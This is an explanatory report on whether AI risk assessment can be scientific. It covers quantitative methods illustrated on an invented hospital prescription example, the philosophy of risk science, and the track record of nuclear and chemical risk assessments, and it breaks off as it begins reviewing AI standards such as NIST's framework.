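# Can AI risk assessment be a science? Quantitative, operational and probabilistic methods

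## What is a risk assessment, and what would make one scientific?

Risk assessment means working out what harm an activity could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Engineers do it for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, toxicologists for chemicals, and banks for loans. Laws, technical standards and company policies now call for it in artificial intelligence (AI), but there is no agreed method. Some assessors rate each danger as, for example, "moderate" or "high". Others build a probability model and simulate the losses, or count the failures that have already happened. A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI model, or a company deciding whether to release it, needs to know how much to trust the assessment. That depends a good deal on whether the assessment is in any sense scientific, which risk specialists have debated since their field took shape around 1980.

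### Hazard, risk and uncertainty

A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk is the harm it could cause, together with the likelihood and severity of that harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to a passenger on the *Queen Elizabeth*. An AI model's ability to write software that breaks into computers is also a hazard. The risk also depends on who can access that ability, what defences they would face and what they would do once inside.

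Kaplan and Garrick, both engineering consultants, reduced risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? The answer is a list. Each line holds a risk scenario $s_i$ (a stated chain of events that leads from the hazard to a harm), its probability $p_i$ and a measure of the damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

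In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to draft 100,000 prescriptions a year. One draft in 10,000, or ten a year, contains a dangerous overdose. Dose-checking software blocks nine of the ten on average. A pharmacist reads whatever the software lets through and stops four-fifths of the remaining overdoses, so 0.2 a year reach a patient, or one every five years. Half of those patients recover fully, 40% suffer permanent injury and 10% die.

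| Scenario after a dangerous draft | Times per year | Consequence | Times per year, this or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software blocks the order | 9 | Short delay | 10 |
| Pharmacist stops it | 0.8 | Longer delay | 1 |
| Patient receives it and recovers | 0.1 | Extra days in hospital | 0.2 |
| Patient receives it and suffers injury | 0.08 | Permanent injury | 0.1 |
| Patient receives it and dies | 0.02 | Death | 0.02 |

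The last column adds up the frequencies from the bottom. Plotting it against the damage gives what Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve, and they insisted that the risk is the whole curve, not its average. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, professional analysts often use "risk" to mean a single number, the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its severity. For the hospital that number is 0.02 deaths a year. A factory that has one accident in 5,000 years, killing a hundred people, has the same number, but few people would call the two risks equal. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, list both the triplets and the average among several ways to describe a risk, and add that no such description is the risk itself.

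No list of scenarios is complete. Critics raised this point against the American reactor study of 1975, and Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. Analysts can estimate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using the fact that no unlisted scenario has occurred in all the years of operation so far. This works tolerably for a machine with thousands of operating years behind it. An AI model released last month has only a short accident-free record, so the probability assigned to "other" depends mostly on the analyst's judgment.

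Kaplan and Garrick split the usual meaning of "probability" in two, using "frequency" for a count over repeated trials and keeping "probability" for a measure of a state of knowledge. They set the scale for probability with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives a statement a probability of 0.632 is as confident in it as they would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Because nobody knows the true frequencies in advance, Kaplan and Garrick's fuller definition of risk replaces each single $p_i$ with a probability distribution over the possible frequencies.

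Risk assessment involves two kinds of uncertainty, which *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) explains with a die. If the die is fair, each face has a one in six chance and only the outcome of the throw is uncertain. This is aleatory uncertainty, or chance variation. If the die may be loaded, the chances themselves are uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. In the hospital, uncertainty about which year the next overdose will happen is aleatory. Uncertainty about whether the rate is 0.2 or 0.9 a year is epistemic, and better records would reduce it.

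### Five tools on one example

An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches at each safeguard, according to whether it works. The table above is an event tree written as a list. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along each branch, using the rule that the probability of A and B together equals the probability of A times the probability of B *given* A. The pharmacists' miss rate must therefore be the rate for orders that the software has let through, which is 20%. Suppose that pharmacists miss only 10% of a random sample of wrong orders. Multiplying ten drafts a year by 10% for the software and this 10% for the pharmacist would give 0.1 overdoses a year, half the true figure.

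A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from the harm back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. An overdose reaches a patient if the draft is wrong *and* the software fails *and* the pharmacist fails. The software fails if staff have muted its alerts (5% of wrong orders) *or* if its tables lack the drug (a further 5%). We multiply probabilities at an "and", again making each one conditional on the failures before it, and add them at an "or" when the causes cannot occur together.

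Neither tree shows why the two safeguards tend to fail together, but a Bayesian network can. It is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every state of its causes. Here the common cause is the night shift. A fifth of the orders come at night, when the software and the pharmacist each miss 30% of overdoses, compared with 5% each by day. The chance that both fail is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.02, or 0.2 overdoses a year from ten dangerous drafts, as before. The network can also be used to reason from effects to causes. If an overdose has reached a patient, the probability that it happened at night is 0.018 / 0.02, or 90%.

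All these inputs are estimates, and Monte Carlo simulation shows how uncertain they make the result. A computer draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the outcome and repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose the hospital's analysts are 90% sure that the yearly number of dangerous drafts is within a factor of three of ten, and that each of the two miss rates is within a factor of two of its central value. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the simulated rate of overdoses reaching patients has a median of 0.2 a year and falls between about 0.05 and 0.9 in 90% of the runs. Multiplying the three worst values would give 2.4 a year, which is far too pessimistic because all three are unlikely to be that bad at once.

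Where no data exist, risk assessors can use expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical estimates from experts and combining them. The hospital has no record of how often such an overdose kills, so it asks five toxicologists, who answer 2%, 5%, 10%, 13% and 20%. Their average is the 10% in the table, which implies one death in fifty years. Using only the lowest estimate would imply one death in 250 years, and using only the highest would imply one in 25. Paté-Cornell describes several ways to handle this disagreement: weight the experts by their credibility, pick one of them, or have them meet to compare their sources and reasoning. In a Delphi study, a common variant, the experts answer in rounds and revise their figures after seeing or discussing those of the others. She considers expert opinion essential but controversial, because some experts may not know what they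 do not know. She would therefore consult each expert only on the parts of a problem where they have real experience, which is hard to do for a hazard that nobody has experienced.

### Words, bands and numbers

Many assessments do not produce a distribution. A qualitative result describes the risk in words, such as "serious but unlikely". A semi-quantitative result places likelihood and severity in numbered bands and combines the numbers. For example, the hospital might rate overdose deaths 2 out of 5 for likelihood and 5 out of 5 for severity, then multiply to get 10. Such scores rank risks but do not measure them, so a score of 10 need not mean twice the risk of a score of 5. A quantitative result gives frequencies and losses in units that someone could in principle count.

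Paté-Cornell accepts qualitative judgement in an emergency, or where the right action is obvious. Otherwise, she objects that it gives no consistent way to compare risks and usually ignores dependencies. In the hospital example, the word "unlikely" would not show the effect of the night shift.

Terje Aven, a professor at the University of Stavanger in Norway and the most prolific writer on these foundations, puts less faith in numbers alone. In a University of Stavanger (2025) podcast, he said that even the death rate for commercial flying, roughly 0.1 to 0.5 per million flights in recent years, needs a qualitative judgement that the data are relevant and the evidence strong. Where knowledge is poor, he would accept a statement such as "not likely, less than 1% in our judgement, and the evidence is relatively weak", as long as the evidence is presented with it. He thinks surprises cannot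 be quantified at all. Kaplan and Garrick held nearly the opposite view. They called probability the science of handling the *lack* of data, and so thought there was nothing else to use when data run short.

Flage, Aven and colleagues make a strong argument in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*. Two assessors can assign the same probability to an event, one from reliable models and plentiful data, the other from strong assumptions and little else. A decision maker who sees only the number cannot tell them apart. The second assessor ought to report a wider distribution, as Kaplan and Garrick could reply, but a wider spread around the hospital's 10% would still not show that all five toxicologists had relied on the same old case report. Flage and colleagues therefore want every assessment to include the background knowledge along with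 the probabilities.

### Assessing a risk, accepting it and managing it

After estimating one death in fifty years, the hospital must still decide whether to keep the system. OPSS, the British government's product safety office, distinguishes risk assessment from risk evaluation and risk management in its risk lexicon. Risk evaluation combines the outcome of an assessment with policy considerations, such as public perception and wider organisational aims. Risk management means eliminating, controlling or mitigating the risk. For the hospital, the assessment produces the table, and the board then judges whether the figures are acceptable. The hospital might manage the risk by adding a second pharmacist at night. If that cut the night-time miss rate from 30% to 10%, overdoses reaching patients would fall from 0.2 to 0.08 a year.

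The middle step cannot be calculated. International standards define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. For society as a whole, *Risk Analysis as Regulatory Science* divides this into a risk assessed in a reproducible manner and a social consensus on what level is intolerable. Kaplan and Garrick argued that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a rational person takes one on only for its benefits and refuses it if the same benefit is available with less risk. The board therefore has to compare options. If doctors writing their own prescriptions made six dangerous errors a year and the same safeguards caught them at the same rate, the baseline risk without AI would be 0.12 overdoses a year reaching patients. The extra 0.08 due to AI is called the uplift, and the board can weigh it against any time the system saves doctors.

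People use the term "risk assessment" differently. A statement of principles for the Society for Risk Analysis (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2018, in *Risk Analysis*) includes "determining the significance of the risk using relevant criteria" in risk assessment. A document called a risk assessment may therefore contain a verdict of "safe enough", which is only partly a measurement.

### Is risk analysis a science?

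*Is Risk Analysis Scientific?* (Hansson and Aven, 2014) characterises scientific knowledge by its subject matter, its success in developing the best available knowledge on that subject, and the norms that guide its investigations. Science, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defines it, supplies the best-warranted statements that anyone can make at the time, and some of these will turn out to be false. *Risk assessment and risk management* (Aven, 2016) accordingly treats knowledge as justified belief and drops the traditional requirement that it also be true. Aven argues that engineers who conclude from tests and models that a structure will not bear a certain load know something about the structure, even though they could be wrong.

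To find where values come in, Hansson and Aven lay out five elements between the raw data and the choice. In the hospital, the *evidence* would be the log of drafts, the tests of the software and the pharmacists' error records. The *knowledge base* would be what the specialists take as given based on that evidence, for instance that one draft in 10,000 is dangerous. In the *broad risk evaluation*, the specialists would sum up how large and how uncertain the risk is. The *decision maker's review* would then add what the specialists left out, such as cost, staffing and the hospital's reputation. The final element is the *decision*.

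The first two elements should be free of non-epistemic values, which Stamenkovic, in a paper on Hansson's account of science, defines as social, moral, economic or political values that do not serve the search for truth. Values play a part from the third element on. That element, the broad risk evaluation, is the last one that experts carry out. It takes in the decision makers' values, but Aven explains that only experts can do it because somebody has to decide which remote possibilities to disregard. No amount of testing can rule out a rare failure that appears in 25 years, and a layperson cannot tell which such failures are worth worrying about. The evidence needed to act on a claim also differs from the evidence needed to accept it into the body of science. A suspicion that the model confuses two drugs with similar names might justify a warning label even if the evidence is far too weak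 to publish. Aven places the scientific committees that write such evaluations in a "no man's land" between science and policy, where critics often attack them over values.

Hansson and Aven conclude that risk analysis is a scientific field if one takes it to consist mainly of two bodies of knowledge: knowledge about risk-related events and processes, and the concepts, methods and models for understanding and handling risk. However, Aven (2018), in *An Emerging New Risk Analysis Science*, concedes that risk analysis is "not broadly accepted as a science in itself", which he attributes to a lack of explanatory power and the large uncertainties. A publisher's article, KeAi's *What are risk sciences?*, quotes a researcher who sees an ecosystem of connected research rather than a single discipline. Support for calling risk analysis a science is also narrower than the number of documents suggests.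 Aven led the expert groups behind the society's glossary and its principles, so these texts largely represent one school, and Ylönen and Aven (2025), in *A framework for understanding and dealing with tensions in risk science*, acknowledge that rival schools exist.

### A science of methods and an assessment of one system

A reader who accepts this conclusion still knows little about any particular assessment. Aven distinguishes the generic work of developing concepts, methods and models for assessing and managing any kind of risk from the work of assessing the risk of one specific activity, such as an offshore platform or an investment. In his account, the generic work largely defines the science. A specific assessment may also contribute to it if it produces new knowledge, for example about how a method behaves in practice.

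The generic work can meet ordinary scientific standards because its claims apply to many cases. If someone proposes a better way to combine expert estimates, other researchers can test it on hundreds of questions with known answers and publish the failures. A specific assessment often has to predict a rare event in a single system from thin data. A sound method cannot make up for too little data, just as sound polling theory cannot make a poll of twelve people reliable. The physicist Alvin Weinberg made the point about rare events in 1981, in the first issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*. *Risk Analysis Foundations* (Aven, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) recounts that Weinberg and his fellow editorialist Robert Cumming found risk assessment full of "trans-scientific" questions, which can be put to science but which science cannot answer. The two editorialists concluded that risk assessment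 is not a scientific method, if scientific method means accurate estimation and prediction.

Aven agrees that, by the traditional criteria, assessments generally fail when the uncertainties are large. He proposes changing the purpose of an assessment to describing what the analysts know and do not know. One can then ask whether it does so soundly, usefully, reliably and validly. An analysis is reliable to the extent that repeating it gives the same result, and valid to the extent that it describes what it is meant to describe. By these criteria, each assessment can be judged more or less scientific.

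A drawback of this change is that no event can show a probability to be false if it only describes the analysts' state of mind. Aven agreed in the podcast that there is no such thing as a correct subjective probability. If an analyst writes "less than 1%, weak evidence" and the event happens the following week, she has not contradicted herself. Her estimate may be an honest description of ignorance, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a system usually wants to know something about the system.

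### Four tests

Four requirements come out of this debate, and any method of assessing AI risk can be held against them.

The first is a specified procedure, with instructions complete enough for a competent outsider to carry out the assessment without further help. The instructions should cover where the scenarios come from, which data count, how to choose the experts and how to combine their answers. The society's principles similarly require the basis for every choice to be clear and open to critique. An assessment that reports the average of five toxicologists' answers without explaining how the hospital found them does not meet this requirement.

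A scientific risk assessment should also be reproducible, meaning that another team given the same question should reach the same result, or nearly the same. Kaplan and Garrick thought this followed from the nature of probability. Borrowing from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, they wrote that two rational beings with identical evidence must assess a risk identically. But real teams never have identical evidence. A second team at the hospital would probably ask five different toxicologists, and it would take an experiment to find out whether the two teams' answers agree.

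An assessment should also be testable, or falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against it. This is a stricter requirement than Aven's. The hospital's figure for overdoses is testable, since nine overdoses in ten years would be strong evidence against an estimate of two. Its figure for deaths, one in fifty years, is much harder to check in one hospital. *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, a defence of value-neutral risk assessment, accepts that predictions about risk may be untestable in practice, even though they concern events that are observable in principle. Predictions about the gravest harms that people fear from AI could be especially hard to test.

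The last requirement is that a risk assessment state its value judgements explicitly. Nobody in this debate expects to remove them altogether. Even *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, which argues that the analysis and interpretation of evidence can be neutral, accepts that values unavoidably shape which risks to study, how to frame them and how to weigh their consequences. The hospital's table gives every death the same weight, whatever the patient's age, and leaves out the distress of the pharmacist who let the order through. Both choices may be defensible, but a patient or a nurse can object to them only if the assessment discloses them.

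## How reliable has quantitative risk assessment been in older industries?

Nuclear engineers have been calculating the probability of accidents for about fifty years, and chemical safety specialists for almost as long. Their record is the best available evidence of how well quantitative risk assessment works. Serious accidents are so rare that comparing the predictions with the accidents that followed tells us little about their accuracy. Another check is to give several teams the same plant and see whether they get the same answer. When European researchers did this with an ammonia store around 2000, some of the answers differed by a factor of more than 20,000.

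### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, usually called WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the work. His team analysed two plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, and used them to represent a hundred American reactors.

The team drew event trees that began with a mishap such as a broken cooling pipe, and used fault trees to calculate how likely each safety system was to fail, based on the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. For the branches that ended in melted fuel, the team calculated how the containment building might fail, how much radioactivity would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people would die. They estimated that there would be one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one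 reactor running for one year), and that most melts would kill nobody outside the plant. For a hundred reactors, the executive summary put the chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing that many.

Dependence between failures was the hard part to estimate, as it was with the hospital's night shift. Suppose that two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million demands. If whatever stops one always stops the other, both fail once in 1,000. Rasmussen's team had few data on shared causes, so it took the geometric mean of the two extremes (their midpoint on a logarithmic scale), here about one in 32,000. But the records of single pumps are consistent with any value between the extremes. In March 1975, while the study was still in draft, a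 worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to cables that served several safety systems.

Critics attacked the study's estimates of consequences as well as its probabilities. A study group of the American Physical Society found that the draft had greatly underestimated delayed cancer deaths from low doses of radiation over large areas. The NRC then asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. In 1978 the reviewers praised the use of event trees and fault trees and recommended them for wider use, but they were much harsher about the numbers. The study made the risk look too high by giving operators too little credit for improvising during an accident, and too low by dealing badly with failures that had a shared cause and with accidents that nobody had listed. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's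 figure of one in 20,000 was too high or too low. They were certain that the study understated its margin of error, but could not say by how much. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable.

About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost much of its cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe, whereas WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, equipment upsets and human error contributed more to the risk. After the accident, that finding looked like a warning the industry had missed, and the NRC's inquiry urged the agency to make more use of such analyses.

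The study thus recovered its standing because it had correctly identified which dangers mattered. The accident did not support its overall estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. American power reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied about a 2% chance of a melt in that time.

### NUREG-1150

The NRC's next major study, NUREG-1150, appeared in final form in 1990 and covered five plants. It addressed the complaint about error margins. When tests could not determine a quantity, such as the pressure at which a containment building would burst, panels of experts gave probability distributions for it through a formal elicitation procedure. Monte Carlo simulation then used these distributions to produce a range for each result. For Surry, the mean frequency of core damage from causes inside the plant was about 4 in 100,000 a year, with a 90%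 range from 0.7 to 13 in 100,000. The analysts also calculated the risks from fires and earthquakes at two of the plants, which WASH-1400 had done little to analyze.

The earthquake results still depended heavily on the choice of experts. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, had rival estimates of how often strong earthquakes strike the eastern United States, and NUREG-1150 reported results from both. At Peach Bottom, the mean core-damage frequency was about 25 times higher with the Livermore estimates than with the institute's.

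Whether an error of that size matters depends on what the figure is for. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, point out that for two of the five reactors, the upper estimate of the risk of an early death was a tenth of the target. The conclusion that those two plants met the target is therefore reliable only if the estimate is accurate to within a factor of ten.

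### Counting meltdowns

Power reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400's frequency implies about one core melt so far. Five large reactors have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. A single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. If they count as one accident, the total is three, and the chance of three or more under WASH-1400's frequency is about 8%, which is some evidence against the prediction but doesn't refute it. If all five meltdowns had been independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%, and the prediction would look plainly wrong.

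It is also unclear which reactors belong in the comparison. Rasmussen's team analysed two American designs, and Chernobyl was a Soviet type with an instability that neither has. American reactors alone have had one meltdown in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. The study implies an expected 0.25 meltdowns over that period, which gives a 22% chance of at least one. Adding early and experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966, makes the record look much worse. Defenders of the industry reply that owners improved their plants after each accident, so the historical rate overstates the present risk. This is probably true, but it also makes any prediction harder to refute, because the plants it was made for have since changed.

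A single plant's accident-free record is very weak evidence that its risk assessment was correct. Rae and colleagues observe that forty years without an accident is negligible support for an assessment that predicts one accident in a million years.

### Several teams, one plant

Checking whether assessors agree with each other takes much less time. If they get very different answers from the same method, the method cannot be accurate. Agreement does not prove that it is accurate, because the assessors could all be making the same mistake.

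The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has run several such tests. *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) covers four of them, on system reliability, common-cause failures, human error and accident sequences. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that in an early exercise on system reliability, the error range each team gave for its own result was significantly narrower than the spread between the teams. Lewis's group had also complained that the error ranges in WASH-1400 were too narrow.

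From 1988 to 1990, eleven teams from several European countries analysed the same ammonia store. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000) recall in *ASSURANCE* that the final risk figures differed very widely and that the exercise could not explain why in enough detail. The site had a sea terminal, a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, a pipeline and pressurised storage, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. The Commission's Joint Research Centre wanted to establish the state of the art, assess the uncertainties and move Europe towards common approaches. One participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to run its own software twice, once quickly with the default settings and once in detail, while a Dutch ministry ran the quick version independently. This would help to separate the effect of the team from the effect of the method. The organisers published their results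 in 1991 and 1992.

The JRC and Denmark's Risø National Laboratory therefore organised a second exercise, ASSURANCE, which ran from 1998 to 2001. The seven teams included Britain's safety regulator, the French institute INERIS, the Dutch research organisation TNO and the consultancy Det Norske Veritas. The plant was again a real ammonia store, with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurised tanks of 100 tonnes each, a ship terminal, a pipeline and a station for trucks. The teams had the same documents, shared one site visit and questioned the staff. The organisers invented the plant's weather and surroundings to hide its identity, and gave it more neighbours than it really had. Each team looked for hazards and calculated the risk in its own way, and all seven also assessed the same eleven accident scenarios.

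Six of the seven teams worked with frequencies. The table gives their highest and lowest estimates for six of the scenarios, and the ratio between the two before and after the organisers had the teams recalculate with common assumptions.

| Accident | Highest estimate: once in | Lowest estimate: once in | Ratio | Ratio after recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 270 years | 6.7 million years | 25,000 | 14,000 |
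| 10-inch pipe breaks | 2,500 years | 50 million years | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe breaks at a pressurised tank | 4,300 years | 29 million years | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 170 years | 240,000 years | 1,400 | 600 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 4.3 million years | 670 million years | 150 | 3,100 |
| Pressurised tank bursts | 77,000 years | 2 million years | 26 | 33 |

Much of the disagreement about pipes arose because the teams made different assumptions about the plant. For the main feed pipe, one team analysed 10 metres, another 50, and the rest between 850 and 1,000. One team assumed the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed it was in use all year. The organisers then told everyone to analyse 10 metres of each pipe, and fixed the hours of use and the number of deliveries. After that, the estimates for the 10-inch pipe, which had differed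 by a factor of 20,000, agreed to within a factor of six.

Lauridsen and colleagues write that the recalculation reduced the spread of estimates to one or two orders of magnitude for everything except the truck unloading arm, but their table doesn't support this. The estimates for a burst truck tank moved further apart because one team raised its figure more than 600-fold, and the estimates for the ship unloading arm still differed by a factor of 600.

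In the most instructive case, the truck unloading arm, one team broke the accident down into four causes: a mechanical break, a truck driving off by accident, a defective flange and a badly connected flange. Failure data existed only for the mechanical break, so the team guessed the other three, and those guesses made up most of its total. The organisers called the result exceptionally pessimistic and noted that without it the estimates would have spanned no more than two orders of magnitude. They may be right, but trucks do drive off with the hose attached, and the teams that agreed with each other may have done so because they left out such causes.

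The teams' estimates of the consequences also varied, though usually by less. They calculated how far from each accident the gas would reach a concentration that kills about 1% of people exposed to it for half an hour. For a ruptured ship's tank, their answers ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. Nobody knew how much ammonia evaporates when it spills on water, and the teams assumed anything from 8% to 60%. Estimates for the "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differed because the teams interpreted the phrase differently. Some took it to mean that the tank vanishes and releases everything at once. Others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid, and one team assumed that 40% of the roof would fail.

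These differences led to different estimates of the overall risk. The teams estimated how far from the plant a permanent resident would have a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of being killed. One team's average distance was 125 metres and another's was 1,310 metres, so the second team's danger zone covered more than a hundred times the area. For accidents that happen once in 100,000 years, the estimated number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000. The Dutch limit at that frequency was 10, so all the teams that calculated this figure would still have agreed that the risk to the imaginary neighbourhood exceeded the limit.

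Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that knowledge of the physics was mostly good and that the analysts' judgement accounted for a large part of the spread. They called this "operational" uncertainty, meaning the choices a team makes about data, models, boundaries and simplifications, often influenced by national practice. They rated the definition of the scenario as the most important factor behind the uncertainty. They asked future analysts to define catastrophic scenarios precisely and report every assumption, but the teams' own reports remained unpublished.

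### What the teams agreed on

Despite all this, every team identified the most important hazardous events, and the six that used frequencies largely agreed on their order. Almost all of them put the ship unloading arm among the likeliest accidents. According to the organisers, all six put the burst truck tank among the least likely. But the team that raised its figure 600-fold in the recalculation moved the truck tank from the bottom of its list to fourth out of eleven, so the agreement was a little weaker than it sounds.

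The seventh team counted the independent failures that would have to coincide before an accident could happen. This method ranked a burst truck tank among the most likely accidents and an accident at the ship unloading arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. The organisers objected that counting safety barriers is not enough without judging how strong each one is. Terminology also caused trouble, because "likely event" and "catastrophic event" meant different things to different teams.

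In a later European exercise, nine organisations assessed an imaginary hydrogen filling station. Two of them used a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and severity bands, and reached contradictory results. The University of Pisa placed more than 20 scenarios in the red zone, while GexCon, a Norwegian company, placed all of its scenarios in the green zone, where no further safety measures are necessary. Ham, Marangon and colleagues found in *Benchmark Exercise on Risk Assessment Methods Applied to a Virtual Hydrogen Refuelling Station* that the two had divided the axes very differently. The participants also disagreed about physical facts, with estimates of the chance that a leaked cloud of hydrogen would not ignite ranging from 0 to 85%.

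After ASSURANCE, European researchers began a project called ARAMIS to develop a common method and make results more consistent. *Convergence in risk assessment for SEVESO sites from ASSURANCE results to ARAMIS* describes it as a major step towards common practice. But shared assumptions produce agreement whether or not they are correct. For example, if every team has to analyse 10 metres of pipe, their results will converge even if the real pipe is a kilometre long.

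### Testing one part at a time

Field trials can test the part of a risk assessment that predicts how a gas spreads, although they have to release far less than a 15,000-tonne tank holds. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* (Gant, 2025) reports a comparison in which 21 teams from North America and Europe submitted 27 sets of predictions for six ammonia releases from old trials. Three of the releases were from a 1983 series in the Nevada desert that released between 10 and 41 tonnes at a time. The other three were much smaller and took place in Sweden in 1993 and 1994.

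The organisers supplied the wind, temperature, release rate and other inputs, and compared each team's predicted peak concentrations with the sensor readings. At any given distance, the predictions spanned up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurement, but given appropriate inputs, most models met the accuracy criteria that specialists commonly apply. No class of model, from simple charts to elaborate fluid simulations, was better than the rest.

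Several teams ran the same software and mostly got different answers. *Summary of Results from the Jack Rabbit III International Model Inter-Comparison Exercise* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. One group treated the task like an emergency request, using limited information and cautious guesses about the size of the hole and the weather, while another used more of the supplied inputs. Their results differed significantly. This is the same operational uncertainty seen in ASSURANCE, but here the predictions can be compared with measurements to see which group was closer. Outsiders can check the work because ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III* web page offers the inputs, predictions and measurements for download.

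The measurements had been public for decades, so the teams were not predicting anything unknown. The largest release was also less than a three-hundredth of what the refrigerated tank in ASSURANCE holds, and none of the six was a spill onto open water, the case on which the ASSURANCE teams disagreed most. A good result in Nevada justifies some confidence in the gas model, but it is not evidence of how often an unloading arm breaks or of whether the analysts have thought of every way it could break.

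### The search for validation

*Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) reviews the theoretical, methodological and empirical work on whether these assessments are valid. It notes that there is little such research compared with how widely industry uses the method in design, licensing and operation.

A few years earlier, Rae and colleagues had searched for empirical evidence on whether quantitative risk assessment is reliable and found very little either way. They traced one critic's claim that fault trees underestimate risk, often by many orders of magnitude, to a hypothetical remark. They still rejected the claim that an assessment's total risk estimate is accurate enough to compare with a limit, and they treated the benchmark exercises as a test of that claim. In their view, the practice survives because of inertia and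 because people give it the benefit of the doubt.

Defenders of quantitative risk assessment often answer that the failures come from bad assessments and that good ones are sound. This distinction is useful only if readers can tell good assessments from bad ones. *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Abrahamsson, 2002) describes a study of some twenty Swedish risk analyses whose methods and assumptions differed so much that decision makers would struggle to compare them. The reports also explained too little for most outsiders to verify or reproduce the analyses. To help readers judge quality, Rae and colleagues propose a maturity scale on which an assessment reaches a given level only if it has none of the flaws assigned to the levels below.

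### Useful without being accurate

A better defence is that an assessment can make a plant safer even if its total is wrong. NUREG-1150 found that most of the calculated core-damage frequency at the Zion plant near Chicago came from the failure of one cooling-water system, which both the seals of the main pumps and the emergency pumps depended on. The owner agreed to provide a backup water supply, and the calculated frequency fell from about 34 to 6 in 100,000 a year. The size of that improvement is open to the same doubts as the total, because it comes from the same model, but one failure could have disabled both the seals and the emergency pumps, whatever its frequency.

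Rae and colleagues accept this defence up to a point. They believe that quantitative assessment, done well, probably helps people design safer systems, but admit that they cannot show it. Their earlier paper, *The science and superstition of quantitative risk assessment* (Rae, McDermid and Alexander, 2012), questions whether the benefit comes from the numbers. Engineers who go through a plant system by system will find weaknesses, and there is no evidence that attaching numbers to them helps. Some practitioners also have doubts. Miller, a safety engineer who joined the oil industry in the 1980s, came to believe that risk management needs fundamental changes after working through the surge of modelling that followed the Piper Alpha platform explosion, which killed 167 people in 1988.

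The numbers probably do help with setting priorities. An owner with forty known weaknesses and money to fix five needs some idea of which matter most, and the ASSURANCE teams produced similar rankings even though they disagreed widely about frequencies. But rankings don't help a planner who has to decide how close to an ammonia store people may live. The teams' estimates of how far the lethal zone would extend if one pressurised tank burst ranged from 570 to 3,800 metres.

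## What do the standards, laws and company frameworks for AI specify?

In the ammonia exercise, the estimates for the 10-inch pipe converged once the organisers had fixed the main assumptions. A standard or law could do the same for AI, but it would have to fix the scenarios to assess, the scale for likelihood and severity, the evidence to collect and the calculation that turns the evidence into a result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found at least one rule on AI risk assessment in sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions. But the main instruments mostly fix the steps an assessor follows and the documents to keep. A few also fix part of the scenarios or the evidence. None of those adopted so far fixes the calculation.

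### General standards from NIST and ISO

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under "map", an organisation describes what the system is for and documents the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it has identified. Under "measure", it chooses metrics, starting with the most significant risks, and records which risks it cannot measure. The framework has no scale for likelihood or magnitude, no rule for combining them and no level of tolerable risk. The hospital with the prescription software could follow every step and still describe the risk of an overdose only as "unlikely" and "severe".

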